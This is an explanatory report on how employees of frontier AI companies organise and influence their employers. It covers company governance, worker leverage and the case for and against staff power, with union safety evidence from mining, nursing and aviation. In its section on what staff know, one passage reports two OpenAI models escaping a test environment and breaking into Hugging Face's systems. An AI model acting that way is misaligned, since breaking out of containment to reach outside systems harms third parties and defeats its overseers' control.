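# Worker organising within and across AI companies as a way to govern frontier AI

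## Who builds frontier AI and what it means for staff to have a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems. Since the late 2010s, some of their employees have written letters, refused projects, resigned and started union drives to influence what their employers build, how fast they build it and who may use it. How far such efforts can go depends first on who the employees are and who else has power over the decisions.

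### The companies and their workforces

The main builders of frontier AI in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory Google DeepMind is based in London; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also build highly capable models. Their staff work under very different labour law, since China permits only unions that belong to the state-backed All-China Federation of Trade Unions.

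The two best-known specialist companies are small for their importance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024, so more than four in five employees had been there for less than two years. OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported about 4,500 employees in March and a plan to reach about 8,000. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July 2026, still gave roughly 4,500, but the true number is probably higher by now.

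Google and Meta employ far more people, but most of them don't work on frontier models, so total headcount is of little use. For Google DeepMind, the useful figure is the number of London staff a union would represent. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts it at 1,200. *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, puts it at roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles. Scale matters to an organiser because five hundred signatures would represent nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff but a tiny fraction of Google's.

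### The people who do the work

Researchers devise the methods by which models learn and run experiments to test them. Few people have experience training the largest models, and rival companies compete to hire these people. Engineers build the software, keep the computing clusters running and turn models into products. There are more engineers than researchers, and most are easier to replace, though some know things about a particular system that nobody else does.

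Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study whether the models behave as intended and advise on release. They often see evidence of a risk before anyone else. Refusing work is awkward for them, because if they stop work, the testing stops but training may continue.

Some managers sympathise with staff campaigns, but US labour law places supervisors on the employer's side and largely denies them the protection it gives other employees. Contractors may work on the same project in the same building as staff, but an agency or supplier employs them, so the AI company can end the arrangement without dismissing anyone. Data workers write, label and rate the examples from which models learn, often for outsourcing firms in other countries and on much worse terms.

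The line between well-paid software staff and the workers who produce training data can move. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes how Meta transferred thousands of employees to AI teams in the spring of 2026, where some say they were assigned data labelling. Meta also began recording employees' computer use, including keystrokes and mouse movements, to train its models. One Meta employee in London told Bansal that colleagues who had previously seen no need to organise were now ready to, because of this kind of treatment.

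### Who decides what a company builds

Under ordinary company law in the United States and Britain, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and supervise the executives, and the executives tell the staff what to do. Employees agree to work under direction in return for pay, and their contracts give them no vote. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, by contrast, worker representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board. Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University whom Bansal interviewed, would like to see laws that require elected worker representatives on the boards of technology companies. Neither American nor British law requires them now.

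Anthropic offers the most detailed public example of how control works at a frontier company, because it had to describe its structure before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust chooses four of the seven directors and shareholders choose the other three in the general vote. Existing trustees appoint new ones.

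Neither body runs the company day to day. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the trust and the founders choose directors, the board supervises management, and executives and staff decide how to train, price and release the model. Staff therefore make many decisions about Claude, but their superiors delegate the authority to make them and can take it back.

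Investing in Anthropic gives little formal control over it. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in a class with no vote on general matters. Suppliers do have contractual rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used them as pressure. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares will together hold 49.9% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that they will generally be unable to affect the result. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The same insulation would limit a staff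 campaign that tried to work through investors.

Anthropic issues employees Class E stock, which has no financial value and gives them a vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these as specified protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That gives employees a real role in a dispute over who governs the company, but nothing in these descriptions extends it to the release of a model or the choice of a military customer.

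The other companies have different structures. The founders of Google and Meta control their companies through shares with extra votes. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 gave a non-profit foundation the power to appoint the company's directors. Employees as a group do not elect the board at any of these companies.

Customers and governments can influence a company without holding shares. Businesses that pay for coding assistants give the company a reason to build better ones. Governments make the law and also buy AI systems, sometimes for their armed forces, so staff who object to a military contract are objecting to a deal with a customer that can also regulate the company.

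### What a say amounts to

Worker voice is any way for staff to influence an employer's decisions while staying in the job. Examples include a question at a staff meeting, a petition, a seat on a committee and a union contract. These differ greatly in force. An employer can ignore a petition, but staff can hold the employer to the terms of a union contract.

Much of the difference depends on leverage, meaning the harm staff can do to an employer by withholding work, leaving or speaking publicly. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, according to EconoTimes, though this average does not show what the company would lose if any particular person stopped work. The same filing records $3.2 billion of personnel expenses in the first half of 2026, against $8.9 billion for computing and infrastructure. A company that spends so much more on computing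 than on staff can afford to offer a great deal to keep a few people it cannot replace, which gives those people more leverage but may do nothing for their colleagues.

Pay in stock also affects whether employees can afford to campaign publicly or resign. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in Anthropic's pay costs over the year, and cash for $510 million. An employee with a lot of company stock loses money if a public campaign lowers its price. Once the shares trade on a market, though, the employee may be able to sell some and can then better afford to resign.

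Concerted activity is the US labour law term for employees acting together over matters that concern them at work, with or without a union. In May 2026, for example, Meta employees in at least five US offices posted flyers against the recording of their computer use, and more than 1,600 people signed a petition. In June Meta said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Bansal judges that the protest seemed to have some effect, but the recording continued.

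Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that leads to a binding or formal agreement. It normally depends on recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under an order, that the union bargains for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. Recognition is meant to stop an employer from insisting on dealing with workers individually, as the business software company Oracle did. In April 2026, more than 600 laid-off Oracle employees signed a joint letter asking for better severance. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The employees sent those too, without result.

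Unionisation remains rare in the technology industry. Mazo puts union membership in the private technology sector at just under 6%, and the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States, at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh, dates from 2019. The Alphabet Workers Union has operated at Google without recognition since 2021, campaigning for its members without a general right to bargain for the workforce. Google DeepMind's UK staff are now seeking that right through two unions.

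### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of the choice facing a dissatisfied employee. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and gives them a reason to speak up. The Meta employee in London described much the same choice to Bansal, between quitting and doing something about the situation. The employee stayed, took the name "Union Rep" on the company's internal platforms and began to recruit colleagues.

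The option of exit can both strengthen and weaken employees' voice at AI companies. A complaint carries more weight when the employer believes that the person making it might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses those who would have argued hardest. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may draw attention to a problem, but can no longer press for change inside the company.

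Staff's leverage depends on the labour market. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer of 14 years and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year and that engineers no longer had the alternative jobs they once did. Having fewer alternatives pushes staff to speak up rather than leave, but it also weakens their threat to leave. Leading AI researchers are in nearly the opposite position, since rivals would gladly hire them. Their departure hurts their employer, but if they join another frontier company, the work continues there, perhaps faster.

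### Use, pace and warning

Staff have tried to influence three kinds of decision, and a campaign needs to know which of them it is about.

Demands about use concern who may have the systems and for what purpose. The DeepMind organisers whom Steinhorn interviewed want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, and are particularly concerned about technology that would let armies automate killing. In KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, Joshua Carroll, a product manager elsewhere at Google, says he began to organise after seeing what Google and Amazon were doing for Israel during the war in Gaza. An employer can meet a demand about use on its own, by turning down a contract or excusing an employee from a project, although another supplier may then take the contract.

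Pace covers how fast a company develops and releases more capable systems, and how much checking it does first. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more powerful systems, resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had lost ground to new products. Competition makes this the hardest kind of decision for staff at a single company to change, because an employer can always reply that its rivals will not wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes that position in its filing, where it will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants further steps to pace development to apply across the industry. One way for staff to answer this argument is to write joint letters with staff of rival companies, and several such letters appeared in 2026.

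Warning concerns whether staff may tell regulators, journalists, the public or other outsiders about a danger they have seen at work. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, it asked companies to exempt criticism about risk from non-disparagement clauses, which are contract terms that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Colleagues can agree on such a demand even if they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The company would still decide on use or pace, but would find it harder to do so in private.

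Real campaigns mix these aims with concerns about jobs and pay. Mazo describes a first wave of tech worker organising, from about 2014 to 2019, that was mostly about outside issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. Employers ignored or retaliated against many of the protesters, and the next wave turned to pay transparency, reinstatement and unions. Freedman's union has concluded from its own position at Google that it should settle job security first, then make "more powerful demands".

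### An order for the task

Someone who wants to organise, or to judge whether organising works, does best to start with the case for and against it, since employees can be wrong about a technology and nobody outside the company elected them. The next step is to look at other industries, whose experience can show whether organised workers have made dangerous work safer and what happened when they tried to control products as well as working conditions. It makes sense to choose a demand only after that, because the demand determines which decision-maker to address and whether the law obliges an employer to negotiate.

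The means of pressure below are roughly in order of the commitment they require. Signing a letter across several companies requires the least. Refusing work or threatening to leave requires much more, and winning union recognition takes months of patient recruitment but can produce a lasting right to negotiate. Workers need protection from the first signature onward, particularly employees whose visas depend on their jobs and contractors whom a company can drop without explanation. The final problem is keeping whatever the company concedes. Meta can withdraw its 30-minute pause, for example, unless an agreement or a law protects it.

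## Arguments for and against giving AI staff a collective say

The case for giving staff a collective say over frontier AI rests mostly on factual claims: employees know things outsiders don't, companies can't easily replace them, the law leaves important decisions to the companies, and people speak more freely in a group. The case against also rests largely on factual claims, about what staff would ask for if they had more power. One dispute, over whether unelected researchers may obstruct an elected government, is mainly about principle.

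### What staff know

People who build and test a system often learn of its dangers before outsiders do, and managers have commercial reasons to discount bad news. If both claims are true, a company will make better decisions when staff can make managers listen.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It divides the handling of a harm into three steps: an employee or in-house ethicist identifies it, management decides whether it counts as a harm and how to deal with it, and a response follows, which may be a repair or, if staff reject the decision, a protest. Conflict tends to arise at the second step, because managers control it and admitting a harm can threaten a profitable product. In 2020 Google removed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she submitted a paper critical of the kind of language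 model its search business relied on. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that when management overrules an ethicist in this way, the ethicist can only act as any other worker would.

They based the model on 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular contracts. Because they found the cases through English-language news, they would have missed any harm that an employee reported and a manager quietly fixed.

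Workers in these actions claimed a right to be heard because the system governed their own work, because they had made it, or because they knew it closely. Only the third reason supports the argument above, and staff at the large companies mostly relied on the others. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan class the Google letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone strikes, as a claim about the product of one's labour, along with three Microsoft letters against military and immigration contracts. These letters objected to the customer, which doesn't require inside knowledge of the system. A better example of expert warning dates from 1986, when 14 AT&T employees and 30 outside computer scientists told President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too prone to error.

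Insiders do not always notice problems first. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Staff are probably better placed to see a failed safety test before release than damage to an outsider. A public record of incidents, showing who raised each one first and what managers did next, would properly test the claim that insiders notice problems first.

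### Scarcity and how long it lasts

Staff have reason to speak because of what they know, but their employer can listen and carry on as before. The argument from scarcity is that a company cannot safely ignore staff it cannot replace, so they are among the few people able to restrain it.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, examined campaigns between 2013 and 2019 by a community that included academics and campaigners as well as company staff. Belfield attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of talent. The shared culture made the community an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts with common beliefs about their subject and the policies that should follow. Workers were helped by their willingness, in many cases, to act together, and by employers' dependence on highly skilled people, competition for scarce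 recruits, and sales to a public that might take offence. The structure of bargaining was against them, since few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield expected most of this to continue but left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether a larger community would stay united. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 people to 300,000. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* recalled an accomplished technologist saying that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Such scarcity may explain pay packages of $5 million a year or more.

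The record since 2020 has been worse for staff than Belfield's analysis suggested. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched nearly 12,000 newspaper articles and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, and successes such as the end of Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, became rarer. Abdalla acknowledges that editors may simply have reported fewer actions. But companies also retaliated more and signed contracts with clauses that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. Such a clause weakens even irreplaceable staff, because their employer can no longer agree to cancel the contract.

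AI itself may be the larger change. Jacobin introduced its October 2026 interview with Tan, *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting*, by saying that tech workers' power had eroded, especially because of AI. Nolan reports that by June Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In an earlier debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor had predicted that AI companies would be the first to use their tools in place of staff. The few people who direct the automated work could become more valuable for a time, but their colleagues probably will not. Better evidence of workers' leverage would come from how long vacancies stay open and how far a project slips when a team leaves.

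### Thin rules and safety in numbers

The contributor's prediction appeared under the post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* The post also argues that regulation is often ineffective and that companies can influence it, whereas a union has power over a company whether or not the company cooperates. Staff power could therefore supply some of the restraint that the law does not.

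American AI rules are patchy. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) counts more than 350 bills on AI at work, introduced in over 40 states in 2025, while federal leaders tried to stop states from regulating. But the federal government has sometimes intervened itself. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Staff therefore cannot predict whether the government will step in.

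The last step of the argument is the weakest, because staff could respond to thin rules by pushing for better ones, and many have. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), researchers and executives have urged governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. One reply is that legislation takes years, whereas staff can object immediately. That supports staff power as a stopgap, and the case for it would weaken as good laws were passed. Regulators would still need people inside the companies to tell them what was happening there.

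The fourth argument is based on the risk those people take. An employer can easily punish one critic but can't punish several hundred without serious harm to itself, so some true warnings will come out only if people give them together. According to The Information, until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, later asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that some companies publish such policies and accept legal protections such as California's SB 53, while others have a reputation for cracking down on dissenters.

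Having many signatories on a letter protects each signer more than it protects the organisers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that Google retaliated against Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton individually, though both had acted with others. A researcher could find out how much staff hold back out of fear by comparing what they say anonymously with what they will say under their own names.

### Shares, and the wish to go faster

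All of this assumes that staff would use any added power to make their companies more careful. In *Unions for AI safety?*, another debate on the same forum, one commenter called this "the main crux".

One doubt is that staff who hold stock might vote for growth, because they would lose money if development slowed. The Brookings writer thinks employees have less incentive than leaders to maximise the share price. In the earlier forum debate, a commenter made the same point, but only about workers without stock options. This narrower claim fits contractors and content moderators much better than senior researchers, whose pay may consist largely of stock.

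A stronger reply is that the executives and investors who make the decisions now have the same conflict of interest, usually with more money at stake. A staff vote would neither create the problem nor solve it. The size of the conflict also depends on what staff demand. Turning down one military contract may barely affect the share price, whereas halting the next model while rivals carry on could cost employees a lot of money.

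The statement "Pacing the Frontier" fits this pattern. More than 1,200 employees of rival companies had signed it by late July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point, so large shareholders could sign without putting their own company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's flotation offers a way to test whether owning shares discourages employees from criticising the company. If those who have sold their shares are no readier to criticise it, equity was probably not what held them back.

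Staff might also want speed for its own sake. Commenters on the forum suggested that researchers enjoy working at the cutting edge, and one remembered reports of people leaving Google for OpenAI because Google was too slow and cautious. Another, who had spoken to employees at major laboratories, thought they worried less about safety than their managers did, but admitted having little data. In the biggest show of staff power at a frontier company, OpenAI employees threatened to leave en masse in 2023, which brought back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

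*Unions for AI safety?* replied that the right comparison was between a company that has to bargain with a union and one that does not, rather than between workers and shareholders, and that the company with a union would probably be more cautious. Belfield's appendix helps to show when this is right, using the theory of veto players, who are people or groups whose agreement is necessary for any change. The more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the harder it is to change the status quo. Belfield applied the theory to autonomous weapons at a time when few American AI organisations worked on them and a staff veto would have kept things that way. At a frontier company in 2026, the status quo is to train the next model. Bargaining is therefore a more reliable way to prevent new uses of AI than to slow its development, because staff with a veto could block a new contract but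 would need managers to make a fresh decision to slow a programme already under way.

### What surveys can and cannot settle

There appears to be no good public survey of staff at frontier companies, so it is unclear whether they are more cautious than their managers. The best-known figures come from a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But the poll covered researchers in the field at large, and someone can hold such a view and still want to build the next model.

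Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. This suggests that AI workers were unusually willing to leave, at least then. AIWI has invited insiders to complete an anonymous survey that doesn't require them to name their employer. That may make people more honest, but it also makes companies hard to compare.

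Signatures are a poor substitute for a survey of staff. By September more than 1,300 people had signed the July statement, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ roughly 10,000 people, and nobody knows what the non-signers believe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Executives signed too, so the statement is not evidence that staff are more cautious than they are. A useful survey would draw a random sample within each company and put the same questions to managers and staff. It would record how much stock each person held and ask what they would give up to see a model delayed.

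### Loyalty to the industry, and who gets hired

*Unions for AI safety?* could not point to a union that had made speeding up its industry a priority, but American construction unions now come close. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in US nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. Unions whose members build data centres have led the fight against state and national measures to slow their construction, and a coalition of 14 building unions formed a training partnership with OpenAI in March.

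A critic in the earlier forum debate had expected something like this. The critic argued that unions serve their members, and that the interests of oil workers, police officers or dockers can differ sharply from society's. By the same reasoning, the critic thought a union of AI staff would want its employers to commercialise aggressively.

The example of the builders supports the general point but doesn't settle where AI staff would stand. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office and professional employees, has argued that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they enable. Office workers stand to lose jobs to that technology, while electricians gain jobs building the data centres. Frontier engineers are in both positions, because they profit from the industry's growth but may be replaced by their own product. The aims of the few union drives at AI companies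 are better evidence than these analogies. Organisers at Google DeepMind have concentrated on military and authoritarian uses, but one campaign cannot show what unions across the industry would want. Another commenter observed that workers act more often on dangers to themselves than on harms to outsiders, such as pollution, which is a reason for caution in drawing lessons from unions' safety record elsewhere.

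A cautious workforce may not stay cautious. One forum commenter warned that managers will stop hiring safety-minded people if they come to see them as slowing the company down. Cautious employees may also be the first to leave, and those who remain would then choose the union's demands. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his departure in September 2026 amid growing alarm in the industry.

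Staff may also move to companies that share their values, which complicates this. Some of those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic and other start-ups said they wanted to build AI with different values on safety. Such departures can make one workforce more careful and another less so, and organised staff would then push hardest for caution at the companies that need it least. The Brookings writer replies that staff can influence hiring and resist the urge at some laboratories to recruit only "true believers". A union might also protect outspoken employees from dismissal, but it could do little for an applicant whom the company quietly turned down. Rapid hiring makes the outcome harder to predict, because newer staff may not share the culture that Belfield thought success depended on. Companies could use their own interview and exit records to test whether hiring and departures filter staff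 by their views on safety, but outsiders cannot.

### Who elected the researchers

In February 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with combat headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. His reply implies that an elected government, acting within the law, has the legitimacy to decide how to defend the country because citizens can remove it. On this argument, engineers who block its decisions take a power that belongs to the citizens, who have no way to remove them.

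A serious objection to a staff veto is that it could hamper one party's policies more than the other's. AI researchers are not a cross-section of the public, and Abdalla cites evidence that American tech workers lean towards the Democratic Party.

The objection is much weaker against an individual employee's right to refuse work. A staff veto stops the company from doing the work at all, but when one employee refuses a task, the company can give it to someone willing. DeepMind's organisers are seeking this right, which Steinhorn reports would cover surveillance technology as well as military uses.

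Enough refusals can amount to a veto. In 2018 nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. If only those nine could have built it, their personal objections would have decided the matter for everyone. Refusals are therefore more effective when staff are hard to replace, but also harder to defend as personal choices. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring staff to give notice of a refusal, so that the company had time to find other people to do the work.

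Defenders of staff power can also point out that a government's right to choose a policy does not oblige any private company to sell to it. Executives turn customers away, and nobody elected them either. This justifies a company's refusal, but not giving the decision to staff instead of executives. A shared say is easier to justify. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, want working groups of non-managers with "significant ownership" of whether and how their parts of Amazon use AI. The Brookings writer suggests an elected staff representative on the board, or a works council, a body of employees that advises management. Under either arrangement, staff would have to persuade someone else to get their way.

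Whether staff resistance conflicts with the authority of voters depends a lot on which government is buying. The DeepMind campaign in London grew largely out of concern about the Israeli military's use of Google technology in Gaza, which British voters had no part in choosing. Staff can also take their case to elected representatives. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several unions and staff groups said they would not accept their labour being used for war or mass surveillance, and called for pressure on Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Asking for a law respects voters' authority, but continuing to obstruct the work after Congress had considered and rejected a ban would be much harder to reconcile with it.

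The objection hardly applies to the pace of development at present, because companies set that pace for commercial reasons and no electorate has chosen it. If an elected government ordered a faster national programme, staff who tried to slow it would have to answer Nadella's 2019 argument.

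## Whether organised workers have made other industries safer

Unions have campaigned for safer work for well over a century, but their effect is hard to measure. Dangerous workplaces are probably more likely to unionise, and union members seem readier to report injuries, so a simple count of injuries can make unions look harmful. The better studies try to correct for both problems. Who is at risk also matters. Coal mining mainly endangers workers, whereas failures in a hospital or an airliner mostly endanger the public, as a dangerous AI system would.

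### Coal mines

The best evidence that unions save workers' lives comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used government records on 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010 to compare injuries per hour worked at union and non-union mines. The comparison adjusted for factors including each mine's size, age, productivity, district and past safety record. Union mines had about 65% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines and nearly a quarter fewer traumatic injuries, a category covering deaths and visible injuries such as fractures, amputations and burns. The margins of error are wide, from 29% to 83% for deaths and from 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries.

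Yet union mines reported 35% more injuries of other kinds, and 15% more injuries overall. Deaths and crushed hands are hard to hide, but a miner with a bad back can choose whether to report it, and a manager can dispute that the work caused it. Non-union miners may keep quiet for fear of reprisal, and some union members may exaggerate. If reporting habits differ in this way, union mines should compare best on deaths and worse on injuries that are easier to hide or dispute, which is the pattern Morantz found. Similarly, if reported incidents rose at an AI company after staff organised, it might only mean that people had stopped hiding them.

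Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine, any of which might explain part of the gap. Comparing the same mine with and without a union removes some of these differences. Among the 164 mines that changed status, deaths were still much lower under a union, but the fall in traumatic injuries was small and could have been chance. Morantz gives this test little weight because about half of those mines went through an upheaval around the same time, such as a new operator or a collapse in production. The study is also hard to replicate because the agency that supplied the data on union status did not allow Morantz to share it.

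The safety benefit of mining unions seems to have come late. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found, if anything, more injuries at union mines. In Morantz's data, union mines had only slightly fewer traumatic injuries until 1998, when the gap began to grow to about a third. It was widest at the largest mines, and the smallest mines showed no benefit. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, needed years to train members to run safety committees and use their legal rights.

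Results from industries other than coal are weaker. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so this comparison better accounts for the fact that dangerous workplaces attract unions. It found no detectable effect on the average accident rate, although unions seemed to reduce rates that were already below two cases a year per 100 full-time workers. More complete reporting by union members may have hidden some improvement, but coal could also be a special case.

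### Nurses and their patients

Nurses' unions are a better test than miners' unions of whether organised workers protect other people, because miners who make a mine safer protect themselves. Ash and Seago (2004), in *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, found that heart-attack mortality was 5.5% lower in hospitals with unionised nurses, after adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals. The working paper, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, covers acute care hospitals in California and puts the gap at 0.8 percentage points, or about eight deaths per thousand heart-attack patients, against an average death rate of 14.6%. Ash and Seago also checked whether some unobserved quality of unionised hospitals could explain the gap, and their estimate changed little. But they compared different hospitals, so they could not show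 that deaths fell after nurses unionised.

In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (2014), Dube, Kaplan and Thompson followed California hospitals from 1996 to 2005, comparing 39 where nurses won a union election with 11 where the union lost. They measured 13 outcomes that earlier research had linked to the quality of nursing, and fixed the list in advance so they could not pick flattering results. After a union victory, 12 of the 13 outcomes improved relative to hospitals where the union had lost. The most notable changes were a fall of about 17% in metabolic emergencies, such as diabetic shock, and a fall of more than half in a group of conditions that includes delusion, disorientation and depression. The average improvement across all 13 outcomes was small, at 6.1% of a standard deviation.

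Nurses tended to unionise where care was getting worse, which explains why a cruder comparison with all other hospitals showed almost no benefit. The largest improvement came in the year of the vote, which is surprisingly quick because a first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate. Managers may have begun to take nurses' complaints more seriously once the union had won. Eleven hospitals are a small comparison group, and most versions of the analysis showed no effect on deaths, so the study does not confirm Ash and Seago's result.

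The evidence from nursing homes is less encouraging. A national study of union elections by Sojourner and colleagues, which Dube and colleagues cite, found no effect on the quality of care. Findings from the pandemic conflict. Dean and colleagues found a 10.8% lower COVID-19 death rate among residents of unionised homes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Unionized nursing homes see fewer COVID-19 deaths, study finds*. George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Experienced Lower COVID-19 Resident Mortality and Worker Infection Rates* reports their estimate that unions in every home could have prevented as many as 8,000 deaths over ten months. But *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes* (Olson, Rajgopal and Bai, 2022) found median death rates of 10.2% in unionised homes and 10.7% in non-unionised homes, a difference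 that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a unionised home. Olson and colleagues object that earlier studies counted a home as unionised if even one staff member, such as a janitor, belonged to a union. Their own study counted only homes that had filed notice of contract negotiations, but they had to match the filings to homes by name. They probably missed some unionised homes, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

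Where patients did benefit, it was probably because they and the nurses wanted the same thing. Ash, Seago and Spetz (2014) argue in *What do health care unions do?* that "health workers' working conditions are patients' care conditions". Having too few nurses on a ward exhausts them and endangers patients. AI staff could make some similar demands, such as more people and time to test a model before release, which would ease the testers' workload and protect the public. But a ban on selling the model to a particular customer would not reduce anyone's workload, so the nursing studies give little reason to expect a union to press for one.

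Nurses' strikes can also harm patients. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010) examines nurses' strikes in New York State. *Collective voices, healthier outcomes* (Abraham-Aggarwal, Díaz-Linhart and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase in hospital deaths as 19.4% for patients admitted during a strike. Dube and colleagues point out that strikes account for very few of a unionised nurse's working days, and unions often give notice and keep emergency cover. At an AI company, staff who monitor systems already in use would need similar cover, but a pause in training a new model would not put anyone in immediate danger.

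### Pilots and confidential reports

Airlines need pilots to admit mistakes that nobody else saw. Under the American Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, a union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sign an agreement to protect employees who report their own errors. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) lists 73 participating airlines and 172 agreements, more of them with pilots than any other group.

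A pilot sends a report to the airline's programme manager, who passes it to a committee with a member from each of the three parties. The committee decides whether the report qualifies and recommends any changes. A pilot whose report qualifies need not fear legal or disciplinary action over it, but reports involving intentional disregard for safety do not qualify. The union helps write the rules and judge each case, which probably makes pilots more willing to trust the process.

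It is hard to say how many accidents the programme has prevented. The inspector general called it highly beneficial to the airlines but found that the FAA did not compile the reports nationally. Reports of the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, came in quarter after quarter. The strict confidentiality that encourages people to report also kept auditors away from the airlines' own records, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether the reports lead to anything.

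Protection can also go too far. In January 2006, an engine test in El Paso killed a contract mechanic. The two pilots reported the accident within a day, and the committee accepted it into the programme. The committee's FAA member had once flown for the pilots' airline, and later passed the airline confidential information from the inspector who had complained about the decision. The inspector general argued that accidents did not belong in the programme, because the authorities investigate them anyway.

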